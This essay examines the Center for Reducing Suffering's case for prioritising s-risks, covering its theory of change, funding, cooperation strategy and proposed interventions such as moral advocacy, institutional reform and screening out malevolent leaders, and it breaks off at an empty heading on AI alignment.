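# The Center for Reducing Suffering: Theory of Change, Research Priorities and Open Questions

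## What the Center for Reducing Suffering is and why it puts the worst futures first

The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) is a small nonprofit think tank that studies how people with limited resources can best reduce severe suffering. Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded it in 2020. It publishes essays, books and lists of open research questions, and runs an introductory course on ethics and a fellowship for newcomers. Baumann came to this work through effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find where money and effort do the most good. Much of the debate over CRS's priorities is among people in that movement.

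CRS works from suffering-focused ethics, a group of moral views that give foremost priority to preventing suffering. In an introduction to these views, the philosopher Simon Knutsson and Vinding say that a view can be more or less suffering-focused. The strictest is negative utilitarianism, which holds that only minimizing suffering matters. Other views grant that happiness has value but give suffering more weight, or include a duty to reduce suffering alongside rights and other duties. The philosopher Thomas Hurka objects that negative utilitarians would have to create nothing at all rather than a world of billions of ecstatic people, one of whom has a brief toothache. This is a serious problem for negative utilitarianism, but not for views that only give suffering heavy weight. Baumann thinks a heavy but finite weight is enough to support CRS's priority.

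The Center's priority is to reduce s-risks, which are risks of intense suffering on an astronomical scale. In *A typology of s-risks*, Baumann (2018) requires suffering several orders of magnitude beyond what exists today, so factory farming does not qualify, terrible as it is. He sorts s-risks by how they would come about. In an incidental s-risk, suffering is a side effect of pursuing some other goal. For example, an advanced AI system might run vast numbers of detailed simulations to predict human behavior, and the simulated minds might be able to suffer. In an agential s-risk, an agent causes harm on purpose. Two powers in an escalating war might threaten atrocities to make each other yield, and then carry them out. A natural s-risk involves no powerful agent. Animals on many planets might starve or be killed by predators, as happens on Earth. (If humans spread those animals to other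 planets, Baumann would call the result incidental.) He worries least about the natural type, since nobody has observed life elsewhere. He also warns that the scenarios anyone can now describe may be a small fraction of all possible s-risks.

### From equal concern to the worst futures

CRS sets out its argument briefly on its *About us* page. It holds that suffering matters equally whoever has it, so the pain of a wild animal, an invertebrate or a sentient machine counts as much as equal pain in a human. (How much an insect can suffer, if it can, is a separate question.) Suffering also matters equally whenever it occurs, so pain shouldn't be discounted merely because it lies in the future. CRS adds the empirical claim that the long-term future contains the vast majority of sentient beings "in expectation". This can be true even if a future with enormous populations is unlikely, as long as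 its population multiplied by its probability still exceeds the present population. Space settlement and digital minds are the usual explanations for how populations could grow that large, as DiGiovanni describes in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a separate research group.

To put the worst futures first, CRS needs the further claim that they contain much of the expected suffering. Expected suffering is the suffering in each possible future multiplied by that future's probability, added up over all futures. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance of a future with 1,000 units of suffering and a 99% chance of a future with 1 unit. The worse future contributes 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units and the other contributes 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, so about 91% of the expected suffering comes from the future with a 1% chance of happening.

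The result depends heavily on the probability of the bad future. At 0.1%, the two futures contribute almost the same expected suffering, about 1 unit each. At 0.01%, the bad future contributes 0.1 units and the ordinary one nearly 1, so the ordinary future takes priority. The ordinary future can also take priority if its suffering is easier to reduce. In the 1% case, a given budget might remove either a hundredth of the suffering expected from the bad future or a fifth of that expected from the ordinary one. Spending it on the bad future would then prevent 0.1 units of suffering, while spending it on the ordinary one would prevent about 0.2.

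Baumann put the question in mathematical form in *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* (2021). He ranks possible futures by how much suffering they contain and asks what share of all expected suffering comes from the worst few percent. By his admittedly arbitrary thresholds, extreme outcomes dominate if the worst 1% account for more than half of expected suffering, or the worst 5% for more than 80%. Another option is to require a Gini coefficient of at least 0.75. This is the standard measure of income inequality, and it runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1.

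Nobody knows the real distribution, so he considers plausible ones. If future suffering is the product of many independent factors, such as how far powerful actors cooperate and which values they hold, it follows a lognormal curve. The Gini coefficient is 0.52 if the curve's width parameter is 1, and 0.84 if it is 2. The wider curve passes the Gini test, but its worst 1% of futures hold only about 37% of the expected suffering, which is below the first threshold. The answer therefore depends on both the definition and the width of the curve, which nobody has measured.

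Baumann also looks at how other bad things are distributed. A few wars account for a very large share of war deaths, which gives some reason to concentrate on preventing the worst wars. Police forces spend a good deal, but not all, of their resources on the worst crimes. Baumann doubts that factory farming is clearly the largest source of present-day suffering by far, as many people believe, once one counts industrial fishing and insect farming. He finds moderate support for the hypothesis and recommends giving a significant fraction of resources to worst cases and the rest to other outcomes. Asked in a public question session why one should single out s-risks, Baumann said that his analysis had not yielded a clear conclusion and called the choice between worst-case and more typical futures "an open question". This is weaker support for focusing on s-risks than one would expect from the *About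 us* page, which simply presents reducing them as the main priority.

Even if suffering were strongly concentrated in a small share of scenarios, it would not follow that people should work on only two or three of them. CRS illustrates this in *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* with word frequencies. In a standard collection of American English, 135 words make up half of all the text. That is a tiny share of the vocabulary, but 135 separate sources of suffering would still be a long list.

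The remaining premise is that s-risks are neglected. Few people work on them, so the best opportunities are probably still available. Baumann adds that the largest funder in effective altruism did not focus on s-risks, which left the work short of money. I would not rely too heavily on this premise, and neither does DiGiovanni, who points out that the best ways to reduce s-risks may be things that others already do for other reasons, such as reducing political polarization.

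### Moral weight and expectations about the future

All of these premises compare suffering with suffering. They help someone who already wants to reduce suffering decide where to focus, but they give no reason to prefer that aim to, say, preventing human extinction so that many happy people can exist. In *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, David Althaus proposes two numbers to help with that choice. The N-ratio is the moral weight someone gives to reducing suffering relative to increasing happiness. The E-ratio is someone's factual estimate of how much happiness the future will hold for each unit of suffering.

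Suppose two people share an E-ratio of 10:1, so each expects ten units of happiness for every unit of suffering. The one with an N-ratio of 1:1 scores the future at 10 − 1 = +9 and has reason to protect it. The other has an N-ratio of 100:1 and scores the same future at 10 − 100 = −90. They disagree only about values. A third person with an N-ratio of 100:1 but an E-ratio of 1,000:1 scores the future at +900, and disagrees with the second only about facts. On Althaus's rule, the more the N-ratio exceeds the E-ratio, the stronger the case for reducing s-risks or otherwise improving the quality of the future; the more the E-ratio exceeds the N-ratio, the stronger the case for preventing extinction. He calls this reasoning simplistic because it ignores how tractable and neglected each problem is, and he doubts that happiness and suffering have objective units.

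One commenter in Baumann's question session thought the disagreement was mostly moral rather than factual. In the commenter's experience, most suffering-focused effective altruists accept that there is a small chance of a future highly optimized for happiness, and that on many moral views this chance dominates the expected value of the future. Baumann answered that moral and factual disagreements both play a significant role, though he guessed that the moral one was bigger. He added that s-risks would probably not be a top priority for someone who combined his factual beliefs with the values of the philosopher William MacAskill, a leading advocate of longtermism (the view that improving the long-term future should be a top priority). If he is right, better forecasts alone will not persuade most longtermists to adopt CRS's position.

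### What the public thinks

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) tested how ordinary people weigh happiness against suffering, in nine experiments with 5,776 participants in all. In one, 474 Americans imagined a world of people who were either extremely happy, as if falling in love, or extremely unhappy, as if under torture. Those who judged the mix of people said that, on average, about 76% would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world, or roughly three happy people for each unhappy one. Participants may have thought torture more intense than love, so the researchers ran another version with 278 people in which the happiness and suffering were mild and, by stipulation, equally intense. The average fell to about 62%, and the most common answer was 51%.

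A later experiment, with 789 participants, matters most to CRS. Each person compared civilizations that differed only in size, one ten times as large as the other, and rated their preference from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller) through 4 (no preference) to 7 (strongly prefer the larger). One group judged happy civilizations and the other unhappy ones.

| Sizes compared | Happy civilizations | Unhappy civilizations |
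|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 | 5.12 | 3.04 |
| 1 million or 10 million | 4.33 | 2.56 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion | 3.71 | 2.32 |

As the populations grew, people stopped preferring the larger happy civilization and eventually preferred the smaller one, while their preference for the smaller unhappy civilization grew stronger. In *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, CRS infers that people on average value preventing a very large miserable population more than ensuring a very large happy one, and that democratic institutions would set their priorities accordingly if they represented those views. CRS also cites a pilot study in which 172 people wanted about 100 happy people for each unhappy one before they would create a new world. It concedes that nobody tested populations of astronomical size and that worries about overcrowding may have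 affected the answers.

The inference is weaker than those concessions suggest. Two other experiments in the same paper, which CRS does not discuss, found no asymmetry. Participants rated adding one extremely happy person to a world about as good as adding one extremely unhappy person was bad. Elsewhere in the paper, participants even preferred adding new suffering people to a miserable world if this raised average happiness, a view CRS would hardly want institutions to represent. The ratios from the main experiments, about 3:1 and 1.6:1, are also low. Read as N-ratios, they would favor s-risk reduction only for someone fairly pessimistic about the future. One of the researchers, commenting on *The psychology of population ethics*, advised caution about basing policy on such answers, because most people have never thought about these questions and often revise their opinions after careful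 reasoning.

### Too unlikely, too remote, too hard

Setting values aside, Baumann says the most likely reasons s-risks might not be worth working on are that they may be too improbable or too far off for anyone to influence now. He currently believes neither but says he could change his mind.

Sceptics about the probability of s-risks can point out that there is no direct evidence of them and that most agents want things other than suffering. CRS replies in *Non-Negligible* that there are many separate routes to astronomical suffering, so ruling out one still leaves the others. The mechanisms are also familiar (cruelty, indifference, nature), and new technology and larger populations could magnify them. Having many routes does raise the total probability. Ten independent routes with a 0.1% chance each, for example, give a combined chance of about 1%. But the routes are not fully independent,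 because nearly all of them need an enormous population, through space settlement or digital minds. If that has only a 5% chance of happening, the combined chance of the routes that depend on it cannot exceed 5%, however many there are.

The objection from remoteness is harder to answer, because it concerns whether people today can influence the far future, and long-term effects are very uncertain. CRS responds by favoring open-ended research and institutions that could keep harmful values or systems from becoming permanent, since neither depends on predicting a particular catastrophe. DiGiovanni explains the focus on institutions by arguing that the world may soon enter a state that lasts for a very long time. If so, people today need to foresee only which state is coming and which is worse, rather than every consequence over millions of years. He grants that even this may be very difficult.

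Another participant in the question session said that Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), thinks s-risks seem less tractable than alignment, though Christiano also expressed some enthusiasm for work on them. CRS mostly answers indirectly, arguing that a little effort may go further where few others are working. Baumann accepts that if little can be done about worst cases, one should work on other scenarios. DiGiovanni responds directly that preventing the worst behavior of AI systems may require solving only parts of the alignment problem, and that alignment would not be enough anyway, because a cruel person could use an obedient system. He still considers the overall comparison unclear.

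An argument that multiplies a tiny probability by a vast amount of suffering looks uncomfortably similar to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and promises an astronomical reward in return. By expected value, paying is worthwhile if the reward is large enough, however little one believes the promise, which seems absurd. One common defense is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but whether a risk falls below it depends on how one describes the risk. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* entry notes that a risk of 1 in 100 per century is also a risk of 1 in 5.2 billion per minute.

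CRS replies that s-risks, taken together, are not improbable enough to ignore. Gregory Lewis notes in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* that people routinely insure against and prevent risks of one in a million. If the combined chance of an s-risk is anywhere near 1%, it is far above that level. But CRS offers no estimate and says nobody can calculate the precise probability. Even if the risk were substantial, the chance that a particular project makes the difference could be minute. In *Facing Up to the Worst*, CRS lists as an open question whether some of the more speculative scenarios come close to Pascal's mugging, and tells prospective fellows that they may legitimately conclude that s-risks are too unlikely or too intractable to be a top priority.

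## The theory of change: research, a lasting community and cooperation

CRS's *Strategic Plan* explains how the organization expects its work to reduce suffering, and begins with three obstacles. Most people agree that suffering is bad, but society routinely ignores beings without political power, such as animals and future generations, so there is little support for measures that would help them. The long-term future is also hard to influence, because nobody knows what it will look like or gets reliable feedback on whether an intervention worked. And most researchers who try to improve it work on AI safety or on existential risk (the risk of extinction or another permanent catastrophe for humanity), not on suffering.

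The third obstacle may be smaller than it sounds. In Baumann's 2020 question session, a participant pointed out that existential risks and s-risks overlap, since many permanent dystopias would also contain astronomical suffering. Some research on existential risk is therefore already research on s-risks, even if it isn't labelled that way.

### From research to action

CRS's plan for overcoming these obstacles starts with research, by CRS or others, into how best to reduce suffering. CRS then passes the results to the effective altruism and animal advocacy movements, which ideally make some of the suggestions their own priorities. Meanwhile, it builds a community that will know more and be able to act later. CRS doesn't mind who does the research and would like to see it spread across many academic disciplines.

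The plan also contains an interactive chart of this theory of change, which CRS updated in December 2025. Readers can click on each arrow to see CRS's confidence in that connection, with its assumptions and reasoning. The accompanying prose doesn't give confidence levels or list its assumptions step by step, though the assumptions are not hard to work out. CRS has changed the prose little since the September 2025 version.

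For the research to help, its conclusions must be right more often than wrong. The lack of feedback that makes long-term influence difficult also makes mistaken conclusions about it hard to notice. CRS knows that researchers can settle on an answer too early. It cites a study in which people considering two competing hypotheses tended to ignore the less plausible one when making predictions, even though they had agreed that it deserved some weight. CRS's remedy is open-ended research into a broad range of risks. This makes fixation on the wrong scenario less likely, but it also gives other movements less definite advice.

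Passing the results to these two movements assumes that they will act on them, but either might find the research interesting without changing its work. CRS itself says that longtermists mostly work on other problems. Animal advocates already care about some of the beings CRS worries about, but CRS observes that most efforts to reduce suffering focus on individuals alive today.

CRS has the least control over whether others adopt its ideas. Its plan gives one example, a proposal to reduce risks from malevolent people in power. CRS takes only partial credit for the proposal because Baumann wrote it with David Althaus of the Center on Long-Term Risk. Someone who fears tyranny can support that proposal without holding suffering-focused views. Ideas that depend more on those views will be harder to pass on if, as Baumann suspects, the disagreement with other longtermists is mainly moral.

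The last step assumes that the community will survive, keep its aims and have some influence when opportunities arise. If each of these four assumptions had an independent 50% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only about 6%. CRS's prospects are better than this suggests, because it doesn't need every step to succeed. The community could grow and learn even if existing movements ignored the research, and one widely adopted proposal could do good even if the community fell apart.

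### Investing in later action

CRS calls its main goal capacity building, by which it means putting future people who want to reduce suffering in a better position to do so. It takes inspiration from patient philanthropy, which means investing money now to give away later, when the sum has grown or donors know more about how to use it. CRS applies this idea to knowledge and community as well as money. In the podcast episode *Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering on global priorities research*, Baumann says that capacity building is the most important thing right now and that CRS is not so focused on having an impact this year or next.

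CRS thinks it is misguided to measure such a project by how many people join, because it also wants a stable movement with healthy norms, good relations with other groups and a better understanding of what reduces suffering, which Baumann calls "wisdom building". These goals follow from the difficulty of long-term influence. If a well-meant intervention can easily backfire, a thousand enthusiastic people with a poor grasp of the problem could do more harm than fifty such people. A movement that doubled in size and then split over a scandal or a doctrinal quarrel might also end up weaker than before.

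The comparison with philanthropy is limited because communities don't grow by themselves as invested money does. Money invested at 5% a year doubles in about 14 years if nobody touches it. But members lose interest, change their minds or take demanding jobs, so some of each year's work only replaces what the movement has lost.

Patience also makes sense only if good opportunities remain once CRS's investments are ready to use. If DiGiovanni is right that the world may soon enter a lasting state, there is reason to act before it does. CRS says in its plan that it doesn't know whether, when or in what form powerful AI will emerge, so it can't say how long its investments have to become useful. Some capacity is useful whether that time is short or long, since a researcher who learns about s-risks this year can advise someone next year. A slow change in academic opinion is useful only if the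 time is long.

### A long plan and a small budget

CRS has pursued this plan with very little money, all of it from individual donors. It spent about £81,000 in 2021 (*2021 year in review and our plans for 2022*, 2022) and about £102,000 in 2022 (*Year in Review 2022*, 2023). Its *2024 Financial Report* (2024) shows that salaries and work tests accounted for about £89,000 of the £90,000 it spent from January to October.

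In November 2025, CRS had just grown from three people to seven. It put its usual yearly budget at about $125,000 and expected to need at least $200,000 in 2026 (CRS, 2025). A reader asked how seven people could work on a budget that some organizations would spend on one salary. Baumann replied in December that many were part-time, so the staff came to about 5 full-time equivalents. He also said that pay was moderate and that he needed no regular salary himself. By late 2026, CRS described itself as having about 3 full-time equivalents and was seeking $100,000 by March 2027 to hire one or two researchers in AI or space governance.

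The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Budget* lists total expenses of about £1.5 million, roughly ten times the $200,000 that CRS expected to need for 2026.

CRS published two books in 2022, *Reasoned Politics* by Vinding and *Avoiding the Worst* by Baumann, and it offers its books for free. In a fundraising appeal, CRS (2024) reported handing out 250 copies of *Avoiding the Worst* at an effective altruism conference in London and distributing thousands of books through digital and physical channels.

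CRS has also started teaching. Its first fellowship on s-risks began in September 2024 and ran online for six weeks, at two to four hours a week. CRS hoped graduates would be better placed to do s-risk research or to join the Center on Long-Term Risk's fellowship. A six-week course on suffering-focused ethics followed in 2026. CRS plans to start a working group, the S-risk and AI Governance Exchange, in January 2027.

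Some of this work has run late. At the end of 2024, CRS planned a second s-risk fellowship for 2025 and the publication that year of *Compassionate Purpose*, Vinding's book on the personal side of reducing suffering. The fellowship was later due to start in February 2026, and as of November 2025 Vinding had only recently finished a first draft of the book. Such delays are not surprising in an organization of this size, but they make a research program spanning many disciplines seem unlikely unless others do most of the research. CRS can more plausibly hope to interest a few capable people who then find jobs and funding elsewhere.

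### How would CRS know it was working?

In the 2020 question session, Baumann said that if CRS succeeded far beyond his expectations within ten years, many more thoughtful people would share its concern about suffering and s-risks, though not necessarily with strongly suffering-focused values. Research on s-risks would also have spread beyond a few effective altruists, for example into academia or other social movements. Failure would mean that the ideas never gained much traction and the work fizzled out. He saw significant evidence that at least an extreme version of this failure was not happening, and he found the engagement and feedback so far encouraging. But CRS had no procedures for measuring its impact, which he called "incredibly hard" for work of this kind.

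The questioner was not fully satisfied, because other groups, such as the Center on Long-Term Risk, could bring about the same success. Seeing it would therefore be only weak evidence that CRS had contributed. Suppose the field had a 60% chance of flourishing if CRS's work mattered and a 50% chance if it didn't. Someone who began with even odds that the work mattered should raise that probability only to about 55% after seeing the field flourish. The questioner granted that the problem is milder for CRS than for most longtermist organizations, since fewer groups could be responsible for the success.

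The problem remains. In its 2025 annual review, the Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) also describes building a community of people interested in reducing s-risks. If someone completes CRS's fellowship, joins the other center's program and then does valuable research, both organizations can fairly claim some credit. CRS could follow up with applicants it narrowly rejected, or ask people who adopted an idea where they first encountered it. Neither method would be precise with so few people, but either would be more informative than counting books.

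CRS's published reviews for 2021, 2022 and 2024 mostly list outputs, such as hires, books, essays and events, and don't estimate what changed as a result. Its *Transparency* page has financial reports for 2021 to 2024 and a feedback form, but no impact evaluation. The questioner in 2020 had suggested a small survey about the quality and impact of CRS's work. In December 2025, CRS asked people interested in suffering reduction to fill in a five-minute survey, announced in *The Center for Reducing Suffering wants input from the suffering reduction community* (2025). Such a survey can help CRS choose what to do next, but it will mostly miss the people CRS has failed to persuade.

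CRS says in *A new course*, the announcement of its ethics course, that suffering-focused ethics remains highly neglected in academia and in wider moral debate, which is one sign of slow progress. Baumann's picture of success did not require everyone to adopt those views, and research on s-risks could spread without them. But more than six of his ten years have passed, and the academic part of that picture looks a long way off.

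### The case for cooperation

CRS relies on others to act, so it has reason to stay on good terms with them. Its focus on the worst futures gives it another reason, because escalating conflict is one way such futures could come about. A movement that fought hard for its own aims could add to the danger it wanted to reduce. CRS also points out that virtually everyone wants to avoid the worst outcomes, including people with other priorities. They do, but they can still disagree about how much to spend on avoiding them, and one person might give an s-risk half of a research budget while another gives it nothing.

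Compromise can help when people disagree. Baumann describes a plausible good future in which society has some moral concern for all sentient beings and stable ways of reaching compromises that benefit each side. His example is cultivated meat, grown from animal cells, which could reduce animal suffering while letting people go on eating meat. Both conditions are necessary. Animals can't negotiate, so even an excellent system for reaching compromises will do little for them unless enough people care to bargain for them.

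In an essay listed among CRS's 2025 publications, Teo Ajantaival, whom CRS hired as a researcher in 2021, proposes a way to organize work around shared aims. He thinks "reduce s-risks" is a poor goal for everyday work because it is abstract and never finished, and people who succeed may have nothing to show for it. He recommends working toward proxies, more concrete goals that tend to make s-risks less likely. A researcher might identify a risk factor, such as hostility between powerful groups, and then choose something to build that would counter it, such as a greater ability to settle disputes. Other proxies include more concern for suffering and safeguards against malevolent people.

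Ajantaival wants these goals to be "common-ground" proxies, meaning that people with different priorities already have reason to support them. Someone who cares only about present-day wars can help improve how states settle disputes without having heard of s-risks. Concrete goals are also easier to measure, which would help CRS because it has difficulty assessing its own work. But Ajantaival warns that a proxy never fully matches the real goal and that people can pursue it too single-mindedly. If CRS measured cooperation by the number of agreements between great powers, for instance, it would count an agreement to expand factory farming as progress.

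For similar reasons, CRS's *The Case for Being Nonpartisan* advises people who want to reduce suffering not to identify with a political tribe, though they may still take strong positions. CRS worries that a cause that becomes identified with one side loses potential supporters on the other and provokes a backlash. Partisan hostility also erodes trust and makes conflict more likely. CRS recommends avoiding sweeping stories about the evils of capitalism or the decay of civilization, since these put off possible allies and can become causes in their own right. It would still not tolerate some views, such as those of fanatics bent on domination or revenge.

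This advice will be hard to follow, partly because CRS hopes to spread its research through two movements, effective altruism and animal welfare. CRS reports that the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, attacked effective altruism as a "Silicon Valley ideology", and that David Sacks, the White House official responsible for AI, shared an article portraying it as a left-wing movement. It also counts animal welfare among the causes that have already become too politicized. CRS has little control over how the public sees these movements, however carefully it chooses its own words.

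### What cooperation costs

Preventing human extinction is the clearest case in which CRS's cooperative approach might conflict with its values. The person described earlier gives suffering a hundred times the weight of happiness and scores the expected future at −90. If a project raises the chance of that future by one percentage point without improving it, this person would consider the world 0.9 points worse. Under the cooperative approach, they would still leave the project alone. In return, they might win support from a much larger group for making the future less bad. If humanity were already almost certain to survive, cutting the expected suffering by 1% would be worth about 1 point, slightly more than the 0.9 points lost to the project.

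Baumann has come to think that "x-risk vs s-risk" may be a false dichotomy, because there are many more ways to improve the long-term future than those two options suggest. Ajantaival makes a similar point by comparing the choice to a lottery in which some tickets are s-risks. Preventing extinction is like buying more tickets, while reducing s-risks is like improving the tickets people already hold, and almost everyone can support that improvement. Both are right that people who prioritize x-risks and people who prioritize s-risks share a good deal of useful work, but the two groups would still disagree about a project that only made humanity more likely to survive.

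Space settlement allows more room for compromise, because people could settle other planets in better or worse ways. If one group wants settlement and another wants to prevent the suffering it might cause, they could agree to settlement with safeguards, such as a ban on exporting factory farms and wild animals.

| Outcome | Value to those who want settlement | Value to those who want to reduce suffering |
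|---|---|---|
| No settlement | 0 | 0 |
| Settlement with safeguards | 9 | −2 |
| Settlement without safeguards | 10 | −10 |

If the two sides fight and each has an even chance of winning, the expected result is 5 for the first group and −5 for the second. Both do better by agreeing on safeguards. Fighting would be better for the second group only if it had more than an 80% chance of stopping settlement altogether, even without counting the danger of the conflict itself. A group as small as CRS has a far smaller chance than that, so it gives up very little by cooperating.

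If the second group had only a 1% chance of stopping settlement, the first could expect 9.9 from going ahead, more than the 9 it would get by accepting safeguards, so it would have no selfish reason to make a deal. The safeguards would have to reduce its expected payoff by less than 0.1, or its members would have to care somewhat about the suffering themselves. CRS notes in its case for nonpartisanship that many people who reject a strongly suffering-focused ethic still accept a duty to reduce severe suffering when they can do so without much sacrifice. For now, CRS can probably achieve more by appealing to that widespread but modest concern than by using its own bargaining power.

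## Weighing s-risk work, moral advocacy and better institutions

CRS's goal is to reduce s-risks, and moral advocacy and better institutions are two possible ways to do that. An animal campaign counts as work on s-risks if it makes future people less willing to tolerate suffering on a vast scale. But a campaign could help animals a great deal today and still do nothing to reduce s-risks.

*How can we reduce s-risks?* (Baumann, 2021) surveys ways to reduce s-risks, including better values, better politics, fewer malevolent leaders, stronger laws against threats, research on bargaining, and AI safety work aimed at preventing the worst outcomes. It leaves out ideas that are likely to cause a backlash, such as trying to stop technological progress altogether. Apart from emphasizing capacity building, it gives no ranking or numerical weights. Neither does CRS's list of open research questions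 or its 2026 essay on institutions, and CRS does not appear to have published a ranking elsewhere. Readers have to infer from CRS's arguments how much voting reform is worth a given amount of animal advocacy.

### One scenario or many

Some of these interventions address only one kind of scenario. For example, designers could give an AI system a surrogate goal so that anyone threatening the system would target something harmless. If the system cared a great deal about keeping some worthless object intact, an extortionist could threaten to destroy the object rather than to torture people, and nobody would suffer if the extortionist carried out the threat. Surrogate goals could be very valuable if the worst futures come from threats between AI systems, but they would not reduce suffering that comes from indifference.

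Other interventions address risk factors, which make many s-risks more likely. In *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, Teo Ajantaival compares them to risk factors in medicine, some of which lead to particular diseases while others damage health in general. Suppose there are ten routes to an s-risk, each with a 0.1% chance. Halving the chance of one route lowers the total by about 0.05 percentage points, and so does cutting the chance of every route by 5%. If there are also ten unknown routes that depend on the same risk factor, reducing that factor enough to cut every route by 5% lowers the total risk by twice as much as halving one route.

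Because of uncertainty, CRS leans toward addressing risk factors such as polarization and indifference to suffering. But reducing political hostility by 5% may be much harder than achieving a technical fix for one scenario, and many more people are already trying to reduce hostility. CRS still lists whether to focus on specific interventions or broad risk factors as a research question.

### Changing what people care about

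Baumann considers the values of future decision-makers arguably the most fundamental influence on how the future goes. Wider moral concern would reduce incidental s-risks fairly directly, because such suffering continues when the people responsible don't know about it, don't care, or don't care enough to pay for an alternative. For example, a company might be able to run its simulations without creating suffering minds at 5% extra cost. Raising the extra cost society will accept from 1% to 10% would then end the suffering, even if most people still cared more about other things. Wider concern would do less to reduce agential s-risks, since a sadist already knows that the victims suffer.

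Baumann thinks it would be surprising if the campaign that helps the most animals this decade were also the best one for the long term. A campaign for larger cages might spare hens much pain but leave most people's view of animals unchanged. Legal recognition for insects might help few animals at first but establish a principle that people later extend to digital minds, though the public might also find it silly. CRS hasn't settled whether advocates should concentrate on wild animals and invertebrates, or whether it is too early to argue for artificial minds. Baumann does expect some overlap between short-term and long-term priorities, since increasing concern for neglected beings is a good rule of thumb for both.

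Moral progress may also fade. If a fifth of a gain in public concern disappeared every generation, only about 11% would remain after ten generations. The gain would matter much more if some institution or technology locked in society's values while the gain was still large. If such a lock-in is unlikely soon, advocates lose less by waiting until they know more.

Advocacy could also make things worse. Vinding (2023), in *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, warns that needlessly antagonistic altruists may turn whatever they value into a target for revenge. Someone who hated animal advocates could hurt them by hurting animals, and few other people would care enough to protect the animals. Successful advocacy has risks too, because people who come to value digital minds may want to create as many as possible. Even if 99% of a trillion digital minds were happy, 10 billion would be unhappy.

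CRS therefore also advocates suffering-focused views, partly to counter the possible downsides of wider concern. Baumann cites an argument by Brian Tomasik, another writer on reducing suffering, that such advocacy may be an especially robust and effective strategy. Tomasik also acknowledges that people who want a large, happy future could respond by promoting their own values, and that the two campaigns might largely cancel out.

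Sometimes advocates may not need to change anyone's values. CRS's *Making Concern for Suffering Common Knowledge* (2026) retells the story of the emperor's new clothes, in which everyone sees that the emperor is naked but keeps quiet because nobody knows what the others see. Vinding's *Making Our Concern for Non-Human Beings Common Knowledge* distinguishes such private knowledge from common knowledge, where everybody knows that everybody else knows. If 60% of voters want stronger protection for animals but most of them believe that only 20% do, publishing a reliable poll might achieve more than further persuasion, and it would provoke less opposition. This approach works only where people are already concerned. Many people may be privately troubled by factory farming, but probably far fewer worry about digital minds in the distant future.

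### Changing how society decides

In *Reducing Suffering: An Institutional Approach* (2026), CRS argues that laws, markets, media and international agreements both express and shape people's values. These institutions create incentives and determine which problems get lasting attention. A ban on a cruel farming practice, for instance, removes the profit from it, and people who grow up under the ban may come to find the practice shocking. Institutional reforms also tend to outlast the politicians who pass them.

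Bad institutions can last just as long, so CRS also recommends regular reviews and sunset clauses, under which a law expires unless legislators renew it. But a sunset clause gives opponents of a good animal welfare law a new chance to defeat it every few years.

CRS puts much of its hope in democracy. It points out that democracies tend to have better health, less political violence and higher animal welfare standards than other countries. It argues that elections, courts and a free press make leaders respond to complaints. Some of the difference may come from wealth, since many democracies are also rich. The argument is weakest for the beings CRS worries about most, because animals and future generations can't vote, and many democracies have enormous factory farms. CRS therefore wants formal ways to take their interests into account.

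Voting reform is one of its proposed ways to reduce polarization. If each voter picks one candidate and the largest share wins, a candidate can win a crowded race with 35% of the vote even if everyone else detests them. If voters can approve of several candidates, a candidate benefits from being acceptable to an opponent's supporters. Other proposals include compulsory voting, public service broadcasting and citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen members of the public discuss an issue and make recommendations.

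In *Reasoned Politics*, Vinding recommends that people first decide which values a policy should serve, and then examine the evidence on which policy serves them best. Two legislators might disagree about a subsidy for cultivated meat because they expect different effects on the number of animals farmed, and research can help with that. If they disagree because only one of them thinks animal suffering matters, only moral argument can help. CRS likewise wants policy proposals to state their factual and moral assumptions separately. The method seems sensible, but it requires people to put aside loyalty to their own side, and Vinding himself stresses how strong the instinct to defend one's group is.

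The main objection to political work is that so many people already do it. Parties, lobbyists and wealthy donors spend heavily on politics, so CRS can't rely on its usual argument that a problem is neglected. CRS's own list of questions includes whether the area is "too intractable, risky, and crowded". An organization as small as CRS would probably add little to a national campaign for proportional representation. It could more plausibly contribute by working out how a legislature should represent animals or future digital minds, since few others are doing so.

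### Keeping malevolent people out of power

Malevolent people can still gain control of good institutions. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), Althaus and Baumann worry about leaders with high levels of psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and sadism, the four traits psychologists call the Dark Tetrad. Such people may be unusually willing to lie and bully their way to power, and once there they can escalate conflicts or inflict suffering for its own sake. Past totalitarian regimes were temporary and covered only part of the world, but Baumann fears that future technology could make a stable global dictatorship possible.

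Althaus and Baumann propose developing tests for malevolence that people can't fake, and using them to screen candidates for powerful positions. They also consider selecting against malevolent traits if it becomes possible to choose among large numbers of embryos, and preventing comparable traits in AI systems.

Screening would be difficult even with a good test. Suppose 2% of candidates are malevolent, and a test catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the others. Among 1,000 candidates, it would flag 18 malevolent people and 98 harmless ones, so about 84% of those flagged would be harmless. Some of the politicians who would have to approve the screening might have reason to fear it, and a ruler could use the test to disqualify rivals. CRS asks how tractable the problem is without new technology, and whether choosing officials by lottery would help. A lottery would at least give no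 advantage to people who crave power.

| Approach | How it would reduce s-risks | Main uncertainty | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider moral concern | Fewer people tolerate suffering as a side effect | Whether new values last | Backlash, or the creation of many more minds |
| Suffering-focused advocacy | More people give priority to severe suffering | Whether the views can spread widely | A contest with people who want a large, happy future |
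| Better institutions | Less conflict and better correction of mistakes | Whether a small group can change much | Bad rules become permanent, or extremists gain seats |
| Reducing malevolence | Fewer cruel people hold power | Whether anyone can detect and exclude them | Rulers use the tests against rivals |

Moral advocacy mainly addresses incidental s-risks, while work on malevolence mainly addresses agential ones. This is a reason to support both, at least until someone shows that one type of s-risk is much more likely than the other.

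### The case for AI alignment

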